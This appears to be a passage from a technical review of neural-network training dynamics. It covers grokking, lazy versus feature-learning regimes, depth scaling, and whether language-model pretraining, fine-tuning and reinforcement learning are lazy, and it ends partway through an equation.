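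This theorem explains delayed generalization better than a sudden jump. The drift is smooth and begins as soon as the fit is complete, so the test error need not plateau on a linear time axis. The theorem also applies to ordinary linear regression, in which the features never change. This matches the earlier examples of grokking in linear models, although *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026) reports that, among fixed features, random ones grok under weight decay while structured ones can overfit. Weight decay can therefore delay generalization with or without feature learning, so the delay alone does not show whether the features changed.

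Two theories from 2026 cover the period between when the network fits its training data and when test accuracy rises. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* links the later feature learning to the small training error that remains after the fit. It predicts that this learning takes time inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. The relation holds until weight decay is so strong that the features stop growing or the network no longer fits the data.

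*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a model with one useful feature and many irrelevant inputs, and finds that grokking can occur without weight decay. Test accuracy can stay low even after the model has given the useful feature nearly the right weight, because what the model learned from the irrelevant inputs still disturbs its predictions. This effect is strongest when the training set is near the largest size that the model can fit exactly. Fitting the data, learning the feature and reaching high test accuracy can therefore happen at three different times.

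### Grokking in kernel machines that update their features

Neural networks and gradient descent are not necessary for grokking. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, obtained it with a kernel method called a Recursive Feature Machine. Its kernel, (xᵀMx′)² in the main experiments, contains a feature matrix M that determines how much each combination of inputs counts. The algorithm repeats two steps:

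1. Fit the training data exactly by kernel regression with the current M.
2. Measure how strongly the fitted function responds to changes in each input direction, averaged over the training examples, and compute a new M from these sensitivities.

Each fit uses a fixed kernel, and the features change only between fits. Each fit is exact, so the training loss is zero at every iteration.

For arithmetic modulo 61, test loss and test accuracy stayed at their initial levels for about eight iterations. Then the loss dropped and accuracy rose quickly to 100 percent. The loss on the correct answer alone followed the same pattern, so neither the accuracy measure nor averaging over the 61 possible answers caused the plateau.

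During those first iterations, M steadily acquired a simple pattern. For addition and subtraction, the entry linking the first number a to the second number b came to depend only on their sum or difference modulo 61. Mallinar and colleagues measured how regular this pattern was and how similar M was to its final version, and both measures improved gradually from the start. The second measure requires the finished model, which limits its use as a warning of the transition. Ordinary kernel regression learned the task easily when they gave it random features with this pattern. Changes in the features therefore caused the transition in these experiments, and the network architecture and optimizer played no part.

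This result supports the importance of feature learning but complicates the idea of a late switch. The features changed from the first iteration, while the test loss was still flat, but their effect on the predictions was abrupt. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) similarly amends Kumar and colleagues' account of neural networks. It finds that the hidden features change slowly but continuously throughout training, while the output layer stays biased towards the training examples until those features are good enough to generalize.

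### Disputes about transformers

The evidence that laziness causes the delay is weaker for transformers than for the quadratic task. With plain gradient descent on squared error, multiplying the output by α multiplies the gradient by about α², so dividing the learning rate by α² keeps the steps comparable. The transformer experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) point out in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that α then has little effect on the size of the early steps, and that the α² correction does harm. At α = 0.15, a value Kumar and colleagues used, the correction would multiply the learning rate by 44. Common versions of AdamW multiply the weight decay by the learning rate, so the weights would also shrink 44 times as fast.

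Singh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 to separate these effects. A larger α lengthened the delay with the α² correction, as Kumar and colleagues had found, but shortened it with a constant learning rate. At a fixed α, a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay also shortened the delay. Singh and colleagues conclude that in this setting α mainly changes how sharply the network turns its outputs into probabilities and does not measure laziness.

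The same objection may apply to another of Kumar and colleagues' transformer experiments. Raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back, which they attribute to a return to lazy training. But if the learning rate followed the α² rule, it fell about eightfold, which alone would more than cancel the fivefold increase in weight decay. The MNIST result could have a similar problem, because the experiment it builds on used AdamW. The quadratic task results do not have this problem, because they came from training with squared error and plain gradient descent.

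Singh and colleagues also found that the transformer's features changed substantially throughout training, including while it was fitting the training set. Kumar and colleagues had seen something similar in their own transformer, which grokked even though its loss soon diverged from that of its linearized version. They therefore describe the transition from lazy to rich training as sufficient but not necessary for grokking.

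Other features of the architecture can matter as much as laziness. Singh and colleagues moved layer normalization, which rescales a layer's inputs to a standard size, to different places in the transformer. Normalizing the inputs of the feedforward layers gave the fastest generalization. Without normalization, these layers used the size of their inputs as a shortcut to memorize the training set. Normalizing only the inputs that determine which tokens the network attends to kept the network from generalizing within 10,000 epochs. Singh and colleagues tested only modular addition, mostly in one-layer transformers, so these effects may be specific to that task.

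Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, provide more direct evidence that feature change matters in transformers. They varied the effective learning rate, which is the size of the training steps relative to the weights. When they regularly rescaled the weights to keep their size constant, a transformer without layer normalization generalized quickly and reliably on modular addition, so the weights don't need to shrink for the network to generalize. In a version with layer normalization, they could trigger grokking when they chose, even after several hundred thousand steps, by raising the learning rate. Raising it to 0.01 changed the features and led to generalization, but raising it to 0.001 did neither.

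A network can change its features and still fail to generalize. After Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization, the transformers with constant-size weights generalized only after weight decay also reduced the scale of the normalized inputs. Without that reduction, the network concentrated its attention too narrowly, much as in Singh and colleagues' failed variant. Feature learning thus lets a network leave its memorizing solution, and the architecture and training settings influence whether it finds one that generalizes.

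### Which solution is preferred, and when the network reaches it

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, ask why the generalizing solution is favoured when both solutions fit the training data. Singular learning theory compares solutions by how much of the surrounding weight space fits almost as well. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within a small amount e of the minimum shrinks roughly as e to the power of the local learning coefficient. This coefficient is d/2 for an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, and lower if many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Among solutions that fit equally well, a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers the one with the lowest coefficient.

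In this view, a network groks when it moves from a memorizing solution with a high coefficient to a generalizing one with a lower coefficient. Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with quadratic activations on addition modulo 53, using 100 random starts, and estimated the coefficient from the training data alone. It rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed during this fall, but the falling coefficient is evidence that the network was still moving towards a simpler solution.

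Their formulas do not predict this fall. For a modulus of 53 and the experiment's 1,024 neurons, the formula for lazy memorization gives a coefficient between about 2,800 and 27,000, while the standard formula for the feature-learning solution gives about 81,000. These results are not strictly comparable, because the lazy formula treats only the output weights as adjustable. Cullen and colleagues note that the feature-learning value would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer distinct neurons. It would have to use fewer than about 340 for the value to fall below the top of the lazy range.

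The theory also does not predict when grokking will happen. It ranks solutions for a Bayesian learner, as in Rubin and colleagues' phase transitions, but does not derive how long gradient descent takes to move from one solution to another. Kumar and colleagues likewise give no formula for the time or amount of data at which their network will grok. Theories that do predict a delay derive it mainly from the speed of weight decay.

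### Training that never repeats an example

All these accounts concern a gap between performance on the training set and on new examples. The gap exists because the network sees the same examples many times and can fit them in a way that fails on new ones. If every training example is new, training directly lowers the expected loss on new data, so the gap disappears. Kumar and colleagues therefore state that grokking is impossible with unlimited data.

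A sudden gain in such training therefore needs a different explanation. The flat stretch has to appear in the training loss itself, at least in the part that depends on the new skill. This can happen when weights that are multiplied together are small, or when training is slow to find a hidden direction. In both cases the network has not yet fitted the examples that require the skill, so the gain cannot come from replacing a memorizing solution.

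## Which regime large language models are pretrained in

The most direct way to measure whether a language model's features change during pretraining is to compute the tangent kernel on a fixed set of inputs at the start of training and again later. The comparison has to include the kernel's direction as well as its size, because a model whose kernel only grows still learns functions in the same order. For 1,000 inputs and one output per input, this takes about 1,000 gradient computations per checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

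A cheaper test needs only the initial weights θ₀ and the final weights θ. It compares the model's actual output f(x; θ) with the linearized prediction

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

which costs about as much as a few ordinary runs of the model. If the two clearly disagree, training was not lazy.

Other tests require retraining the model. In the lazy limit, changing the richness γ does not change the loss curve if the learning rate is scaled in proportion to γ². A loss curve that still depends on γ after this adjustment is therefore evidence of feature learning. Another test is to vary the model's width. As width increases, features change less under a scaling that leads to the NTK, but by about the same amount under μP.

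All these tests need information that is not in the finished weights, such as the initial weights or the exact rules for output scale and learning rates. The largest model in the experiments below has 4.5 billion weights, and most of the models are far smaller, so any conclusion about the biggest commercial models is an extrapolation.

### Agreement across widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They asked whether networks of practical width already behave like the infinitely wide networks that μP describes. They trained image classifiers and transformers of increasing width under μP, then compared their losses, predictions on individual test points and feature kernels. For the transformers, they also compared attention matrices, which record how strongly each token draws on the others.

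On an easy image task, networks only 128 channels wide matched much wider ones for a full pass through five million images. On ImageNet, a harder image collection, matching wider networks required a width of about 512. Transformers needed a width of about 4,000 to do so for one pass through Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Real language models can be wider than that, as GPT-3 is, with a width of 12,288.

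The agreement on language weakened during training as narrower models fell behind wider ones, starting with the narrowest. Vyas and colleagues also averaged the predictions of several narrow networks, which removes most of the randomness due to their initial weights. The average still did worse than a single wide network, so narrow networks also have a systematic disadvantage.

These results support feature learning in wide transformers, but only under μP, which the experimenters chose because it keeps features changing at every width. They did not find the same agreement under NTK scaling. The growing deviations also mean that an infinite-width theory describes the early part of a long pretraining run better than the rest.

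### From very lazy to very rich

A model trained under μP can still be nearly lazy if its γ is small enough. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) varied γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. They trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on streams of fresh or heavily altered images. For each γ, they started with a very large learning rate, lowered it until training converged, then tried a range of smaller rates.

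At small γ, with the learning rate scaled to match, the networks' loss curve did not depend on the exact value of γ, as the lazy limit predicts. Vision transformers reached this limit too, so the transformer architecture does not rule out lazy training. With squared error, the curvature of the loss stayed fixed in lazy runs, while many of its eigenvalues grew in rich runs.

At large γ, the loss stayed on a long plateau and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. During the plateau, the last layer's features were already aligning with the task. This extends the silent alignment described earlier to more realistic networks and data.

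A simple model explains how long the plateau lasts. It is a chain of D equal weights w with output (w^D − 1)/γ, where w starts at 1 and the output has to reach 1. At large γ the weight must grow to about γ^(1/D), and the largest stable learning rate is proportional to γ^(2/D). Escaping the plateau takes a number of steps proportional to γ divided by the learning rate, or

γ^(1 − 2/D),

for three or more layers. With γ = 10,000, that is about 100 steps for four layers and about 1,600 for ten, apart from a constant factor. A deep network therefore needs a long run to benefit from a large γ.

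Networks with large γ usually matched or beat those with γ = 1 when trained for enough steps. In shorter runs, accuracy was lower at large γ, so an experimenter who stopped early could wrongly conclude that strong feature learning hurts performance. Atanasov and colleagues note that earlier studies, which reused a fixed training set, did find that it hurts performance.

Pretraining also uses mostly fresh data, but this work involved no language models and used plain stochastic gradient descent. The grokking experiments showed that changing the output scale can have a different effect under AdamW, which rescales each gradient. A sweep on images therefore shows what transformers can do at each γ, but not the effective γ of a typical language model.

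### What changes inside a language model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more direct measurement in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They trained a GPT-style model with 124 million weights on web text using each of six optimizers, including Adam and Muon. All the runs started from the same weights and used the same data in the same order. At intervals they computed the cosine similarity between the current weights and the initial ones, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They did the same for the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next.

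In the lazy regime, weights and hidden states should stay close to their initial values. After 5,000 steps, both had moved far from those values under every optimizer tested, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that lazy training cannot explain their results.

Cosine similarity doesn't measure the kernel, though. If training rotated all the hidden states together, their similarity to the initial states would drop, but their inner products with one another would stay the same. In Yang and Hu's linear counterexample, too, the activations changed freely while the kernel stayed fixed. Neither case seems likely in a transformer in which every layer trains, but only a kernel measurement or the linearization test would rule them out.

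Models trained with the six optimizers had different hidden states but nearly the same pattern of errors. After 10,000 steps, the losses of the Adam and Muon models differed by about 0.07 on nearly every validation batch. This agreement arose while the hidden states were growing apart, although one might expect it from lazy models, which share an initial kernel. Atanasov and colleagues also found that two rich image networks ended up with similar outputs, as did two lazy ones, so agreement between training runs is poor evidence of laziness.

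The shape of the training loss is not much better evidence of the regime. Zhang and colleagues split each change in loss into the improvement from one training step and the difference in difficulty between one batch and the next. The difference between batches was about 50 times as large as the improvement. Most of the small ups and downs in a language model's training curve therefore come from differences in the text, and curves from different optimizers have the same bumps because they use the same batches.

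They also varied the width. Models with hidden states of 384, 576 and 768 dimensions responded similarly to the learning rate, while a model of width 192 behaved differently. They take this to mean that the narrowest model no longer fits the mean-field description. The test is indirect, but it suggests that even fairly small language models can resemble the wide feature-learning limit in some respects.

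### How depth can make a block nearly linear

A network's hidden states can change a great deal while each layer remains close to linear in its own weights. This can happen in residual networks, the family to which transformers belong. Each block of such a network adds its output to a running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + D^(−p) Fₗ(hₗ).

Here D is the number of blocks, Fₗ is an attention or feedforward block, and p is the depth exponent. The factor D^(−p) reduces each block's contribution as the network gets deeper.

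In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out which exponents are suitable. At the start of training the blocks' outputs have random signs, so D contributions of size D^(−p) add up to about D^(½−p). This sum stays bounded as D grows only if the depth exponent p is at least ½. During training the changes to the blocks' outputs add up instead of cancelling, so each block's change should alter the stream by about 1/D.

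To see what this implies, take a block that multiplies its input by two numbers a and b, both of size about 1, and let training change each by δ. The block's output then changes by

D^(−p) (aδ + bδ + δ²) hₗ.

For the change to be about 1/D, δ has to be about D^(p−1). A linearized block would produce the terms aδ and bδ, and δ² is the nonlinear part. Its size relative to the linear terms is δ, or about D^(p−1).

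| Number of blocks | Nonlinear part, depth exponent ½ | Depth exponent ¾ | Depth exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1 |

The entries leave out constant factors, so only the trend down each column is meaningful. As the network gets deeper, each block becomes lazy with respect to its own weights if the depth exponent is ½, but not if it is 1. The useful range ends at 1, because a larger exponent would make the weights move by more than their own size as depth grows. Dey and colleagues confirmed the trend by simulating this toy network. They call the rule with exponent 1 CompleteP, because every layer keeps learning nonlinearly in its own weights and in those of all earlier layers.

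Even at exponent ½, the network as a whole is not lazy. Suppose 100 blocks initially contribute nothing, and training makes each one add one percent of its input to the stream. The final vector is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times the original. The linearized network would give only 2.0 times, because it adds up the blocks' changes and ignores how each block acts on what the earlier ones have already changed. A network of almost linear blocks can therefore change its features and tangent kernel.

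### What the depth exponent does to performance

Dey and colleagues tested the exponents on transformers trained with AdamW on a mixture of web text, academic prose and code. They wanted to tune the learning rate on a two-layer model and reuse it on deep ones. With 300 million training tokens, only the depth exponent of 1 kept the best learning rate and initial weight size stable from 2 to 128 layers. Greg Yang and colleagues had argued in 2023 that such transfer was impossible at any exponent and that ½ worked best in practice.

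The larger comparison used models with 1.5 billion weights outside the embedding tables, or 1.9 billion in total, trained on 20 tokens per weight. The table gives their validation loss.

| Shape of the model | μP without depth scaling | Depth exponent ½ | Depth exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

An exponent of 1 reduced training compute by 11.8 percent for the 32-layer model and 34.4 percent for the 179-layer model, compared with μP without depth scaling. The average score on tests of common sense, knowledge and reading comprehension rose from 54.3 to 55.2 percent for the 32-layer model and from 52.0 to 54.3 percent for the 179-layer model.

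These savings should not be attributed to avoiding lazy training, because the baseline has no depth scaling, and in the toy simulation that choice led to divergence at large depth rather than to linear blocks. Dey and colleagues attribute the growing gap to settings that suited two layers but no longer suited 179.

The comparison with exponent ½ is more relevant, because blocks approach linearity at that exponent. Exponent ½ did worse than μP without depth scaling at both shapes. But its settings also came from the two-layer model and did not transfer well, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from poor tuning and how much from nearly linear blocks.

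### The same question for spectral optimizers

Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) help separate the two explanations in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, which studies Scion, an optimizer related to Muon. For the hidden layers, both optimizers turn the gradient matrix into an update whose singular values are all equal, so a few strong directions cannot dominate the step. According to Pot and colleagues, developers used Muon to train the Kimi, DeepSeek and Trinity language models. Using Muon doesn't by itself determine which regime those models were in, because the regime also depends on the output scale, depth exponent and learning rates.

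Scion follows the same scaling rules as Adam. With the learning rate scaled as D^(p−1), depth exponents p from ½ to 1 keep the initial signal and the updates stable. Pot and colleagues measured how far the actual change in the hidden state differed from the linearized change in small residual networks trained on handwritten digits. The relative difference shrank as 1/√D with a depth exponent of ½ but did not disappear with an exponent of 1. Without depth scaling, the networks were not lazy, but very deep ones diverged.

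In a GPT-style model trained on web text, the best learning rate carried over from shallow to deep models at both exponents, so successful transfer does not prove that the blocks are learning nonlinearly. When Pot and colleagues took the best result over all learning rates at each depth, only exponent 1 gave steadily lower loss in deeper models. This makes poor tuning a less likely explanation, so the result supports the idea that nonlinear blocks make better use of depth. However, the result comes from a single random seed, and laziness was measured in the digit networks, so the link between laziness and loss is still an inference.

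They also tracked how far the language model's final hidden state moved during training with exponent 1. Adding layers barely changed this distance, as one would expect if deeper models keep learning features.

### A transition far below the width of language models

One result seems to point the other way. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks of three and four layers on small amounts of image data and measured their tangent kernels directly. They recorded the fractional growth of the kernel's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) from the start of training to the point of lowest test loss. They also computed the kernel's effective rank, which estimates how many eigenmodes contribute substantially to learning.

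As the networks widened, the effective rank first rose as a power law, then levelled off. In most cases, the relative growth of the trace began to decline at about the same width. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret this width as the greatest that supports feature learning. It was about 500 for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The feedforward layers of the language model Mistral-7B are 14,336 wide, and those of the Gemma models are 18,432 to 73,728 wide.

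The growth of the trace declined only gradually beyond the transition, so large language models may be closer to feature learning than that comparison suggests. The growth fell roughly as width to the power −0.7 or −0.8. If we extrapolate this trend from a width of 1,000 to 14,336, the growth is still 12 to 16 percent of what it was at the transition. So even if the trend held for language models, their kernels would still change during training.

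More importantly, the networks started from LeCun initialization, a standard rule whose infinite-width limit is the NTK. Under this rule, a network becomes lazy if it is made wide enough. Under μP, features change during training at every width, so there would be no such maximum width. The measured width is specific to one combination of initialization, learning rate and task.

The amount of data matters as well. If a lazy network starts with zero output and fits n labels y exactly, the smallest weight change that does so has squared length

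yᵀK⁻¹y,

where K is again the n × n kernel table. This number can only stay the same or rise when one adds an example. With the 1/√N scaling, a network of N neurons spreads the change over all of them, so each neuron's weights move by about √(yᵀK⁻¹y/N). If the data make yᵀK⁻¹y a hundred times larger, the network has to be a hundred times wider to remain equally lazy. Pretraining does not fit every token exactly, so this formula can't give a critical width for a language model. Still, it explains why a width measured on a small image set is likely to be far too low for a model trained on billions or trillions of tokens. The higher transition for CIFAR-10 than for handwritten digits fits this explanation.

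The trace and the effective rank also miss some feature learning. Suppose a kernel has eigenvalue 2 for one function and 1 for another, and training swaps the two eigenvalues. Both measures stay the same, but the network now learns the second function faster than the first. Because they measure only the size and spread of the eigenvalues, they cannot detect the kernel aligning with the task, which is an important part of feature learning in the theories described earlier.

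Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their widths do not transfer directly to other architectures, and present the comparison with language models as a reason to investigate. Their result is a useful warning that a wide network under a standard initialization can move towards lazy training. Showing that this happens in language models would require the same measurement on a transformer, with a realistic amount of text and a kernel comparison that includes direction.

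### The regime by layer and by training choice

The hidden states of a language model almost certainly change substantially during pretraining. At 124 million weights, their movement under six optimizers is very hard to reconcile with fully lazy training. This conclusion is somewhat less certain for models a thousand times larger, but feature learning did not fade with width under μP or with depth at exponent 1, the rules researchers designed to preserve it.

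The regime of the individual blocks depends on the depth exponent. A very deep model with an exponent of ½ probably has blocks that are close to linear in their own weights. This conclusion is moderately safe because the derivation is simple and two groups have confirmed it, though only in toy models and digit classifiers. The model's raw outputs are linear in the output layer's weights in every regime, so that linearity is not evidence of lazy training.

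The parameterization alone does not determine the regime for a whole training run. Kosson and colleagues, cited by Pot and colleagues, found that for Adam the assumptions behind μP hold only briefly at the start of large-scale training. For most of the run, weight decay keeps the updates consistent across widths.

Weight decay also makes the initial features less likely to persist. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, AdamW shrinks the initial weights to about 5 percent of their size within 100,000 steps, and accumulated updates replace them. In a long run with these settings, the weights are therefore unlikely to stay near their initial values, whatever the network's width.

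Features may change much less late in training than early on. Nikolaou and colleagues mention earlier work on smaller networks in which the tangent kernel changed quickly at first and then very little. If language models behave the same way, the last part of pretraining could be close to lazy relative to a checkpoint from the middle of the run, even though the run as a whole was not. Measuring the kernel at several checkpoints would test this.

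The richness of pretraining is the least certain quantity. In the linear network solved earlier, features changed at γ = 1, but the decrease in loss could accelerate only once γ exceeded about 4.9. The experiments on language models show that features change, but they do not determine the models' γ.

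## Whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are lazy

Pretraining almost certainly changes a language model's features, but later training starts from those learned features rather than random ones. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower task, could therefore be lazy even if pretraining was not. Here θ₀ means the pretrained weights, and the initial kernel is the kernel at those weights.

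A pretrained model often starts close to the right answers, so fine-tuning only has to change its output slightly. Its kernel may also have large eigenvalues for the functions that common tasks depend on, which would keep the weights near their starting point. For example, correcting an error of length 1 takes a weight change of length 0.1 in a mode with eigenvalue 100, but of length 10 in a mode with eigenvalue 0.01.

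### Small, straight and lazy changes

When researchers call fine-tuning a small change, they may mean that the weights move little, that they move in a straight line, or that the tangent kernel stays fixed. These are separate claims, as the network of two multiplied weights shows. Suppose both weights, a and b, start at 0.01 and their product has to reach 0.0004. Each weight moves by only 0.01, but the kernel a² + b² quadruples. If the product has to reach 1 instead, the weights still move in a straight line, but the kernel grows by a factor of 10,000.

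Whether training is lazy depends on whether the kernel stays fixed, not on whether the weights follow a straight path. The path can also be curved when the kernel is fixed. A linear model has a fixed kernel, but if it has two modes with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, its weights first move along the fast mode and then turn almost at right angles to follow the slow one.

### Fine-tuning with prompts

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gave the first kernel account of fine-tuning for language models. It studied models that fill in a missing word. To classify a film review with such a model, one can either attach a new output layer or add a prompt such as "It was ___" and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". The prompt turns classification into filling in a missing word, which the model already did during pretraining.

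The theorem assumes that, with a suitable prompt, the pretrained model's error on the task before fine-tuning goes to zero as the model gets wider. Under some further technical conditions, fine-tuning then becomes lazy in the infinite-width limit. A model with a new, randomly initialized output layer does not satisfy the assumption, because its initial error stays large however wide it is.

They tested this on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model of about 125 million weights, using 16 or 64 examples per class. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier built from the initial kernel. The kernel classifier did nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. The table gives accuracy on some of these tasks with 64 examples per class.

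| Task | Fine-tuning | Initial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| The same, for more varied text (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |

On some tasks, the kernel was within 3 points of fine-tuning when a prompt was used, but up to 16 points behind without one.

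A good kernel score shows only that a lazy solution exists, and fine-tuning may not find it. Malladi and colleagues also linearized the fine-tuned model and compared the kernel before and after training. Eight tasks consistently passed these tests. Five consistently failed, which the researchers attribute to the prompts. The TREC prompt was only a colon, and the SNLI and MNLI prompts joined two sentences with "Maybe", which often produced ungrammatical text. On AG News the kernel did well but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy, apparently because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for lazy training.

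Starting close to the right answers doesn't explain every result. The pretrained model did much better than chance on SNLI and MNLI, where the kernel failed, and barely better than chance on two related tasks where the kernel succeeded.

The tests were also lenient. A linearized model passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. A kernel counted as fixed if its entries changed by less than 2.0 on average, relative to their initial size, so it could nearly triple and still pass. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the thresholds by hand. A tripled kernel may not matter much for learning curves, though, because in the two-weight network with equal starting weights, the fall in the loss speeds up only if the kernel more than triples.

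### Laziness by design

One can also force fine-tuning to be nearly lazy. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. For squared error, they prove that after training time t the weights have moved by at most

C(1 − e^(−λt))/λ,

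where C depends on the initial error and on how sensitive the output is to the weights. Without the penalty the bound is Ct, which grows without limit. With it, the bound never exceeds C/λ.

The experiments mostly used LoRA, which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, one of which starts at zero while the other does not. This resembles the two-weight network with unequal weights, which is lazy if the required change is small compared with the larger weight. The table shows the results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2. The output gap is the distance between the predictions of the fine-tuned model and its linearized counterpart.

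| Penalty λ | Distance the weights moved | Output gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 reduced weight movement more than sevenfold but reduced the output gap by only 17 percent. A weak penalty widened the gap. Small weight changes are therefore a poor substitute for measuring linearity directly.

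Rahimi Afzal and colleagues argue that a penalty can make fine-tuning lazy with little loss of accuracy, and that one can then use the initial kernel to compare fine-tuning choices in advance. Despite the paper's title, they do not claim that ordinary fine-tuning is always lazy.

### When only the relative influences stay fixed

A weaker claim than a fixed kernel may hold more widely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how a training step on one example x changes the model's predictions for another input x′. To first order, the change in the log-probabilities is

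Δ log π(x′) = −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x).

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, K is the current tangent kernel, and A accounts for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. They found that K changes during fine-tuning but that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, illustrates the idea with handwritten digits by tracking how strongly learning one digit affects the predictions for the others. That experiment measured the overall size of each influence, which could stay the same while its direction changed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) makes a related claim about language models, that the kernel's size changes during fine-tuning but its directional structure stays remarkably stable.

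A model whose kernel changes only in size learns the same functions in the same order as a lazy one, but its learning curve can still be abrupt. The two-weight network has such a kernel, and its loss plateaus and then drops suddenly when its starting weights are small and nearly equal. So if the relative influence between examples is stable, we can predict which examples affect each other, but not when the loss will fall.

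Later papers have extended the finding. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the one-step formula to study models that refuse harmless requests, and simplifies the problem by considering only the first token of each answer. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proposes, as a reasonable hypothesis, that the relative influences after pretraining resemble those during pretraining. This needs a direct test because features change so much during pretraining.

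Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, assume stable relative influence to derive how quickly a model gains or loses a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. They note that the evidence for this assumption comes from short supervised fine-tuning runs that train all the weights. In their formula, the probability p of an acceptable answer changes in proportion to p(1 − p) times the change training makes to the model's raw scores.

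Under a constant push, p follows an S-shaped curve. If it starts at 0.1 percent, it takes 6.9 units of time to reach 50 percent, but only 4.4 to climb from 10 to 90 percent. A behaviour can therefore appear fairly suddenly while the underlying scores change at a steady rate. Huang and colleagues also found that models which had lost their safety training relearned it faster than they had first learned it. They attribute the speed-up to changes in the distribution of the model's answers, with the relative kernel held fixed.

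### Straight weight paths in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, recorded how each weight changed during 12 such training runs, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values over time and computed R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every run. The log-probabilities of individual tokens also changed almost linearly.

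The paths were fairly straight even among weights that changed by more than 5 percent, where the average R² was still above 0.7. This suggests that the paths aren't straight only because the weights move too little for the gradient to change much. In one model, the paths stayed about as straight when the learning rate was raised tenfold, although training became less stable and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 42 to 32 percent. The pattern also held when Wang and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, and when they skipped supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

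They attribute the straightness to noise in the rewards. A wrong final answer lowers the probability of every step that led to it, including the correct ones. Rare patterns are hard to learn from such a signal, so the weights drift steadily toward the most common successful patterns. In support of this, adding noise to supervised fine-tuning raised its median R² from 0.43 to 0.58. Their direct comparison of the two kinds of training is less convincing, because the supervised run they report used a different model and a learning rate a thousand times higher than most of the reinforcement-learning runs.

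A weight can also reach an R² of 0.7 without moving steadily. One that approaches its final value exponentially, covering 99 percent of the distance, has an R² of about 0.76. One that stays still for half the run, jumps, and then stays still has an R² of 0.75. Medians above 0.8 are better evidence of a steady drift, and successful extrapolation is better still. Wang and colleagues alternated 20 steps of real training with 100 steps of continuing in the same direction. The model reached 38 percent accuracy on the mathematics competition after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for ordinary training.

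None of this establishes that reinforcement learning is lazy. Wang and colleagues did not compute a tangent kernel. They assumed laziness and derived a nearly constant update direction from it, so the straight paths are consistent with the assumption but do not prove it. To justify the assumption, they cite Malladi and colleagues, whose experiments used a much smaller model and a few dozen to a few hundred examples.

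One of their measurements does point towards laziness. If a layer's weights and inputs both change steadily, its output contains a term that grows as t², the product of the two changes. This term was very small in the layer they examined. A stronger test would compare two ways of extrapolating from the weights θ₀ and θ₁ of two checkpoints. Along the line between them, a lazy network satisfies

f(θ₀ + β(θ₁ − θ₀)) = f(θ₀) + β(f(θ₁) − f(θ₀)),

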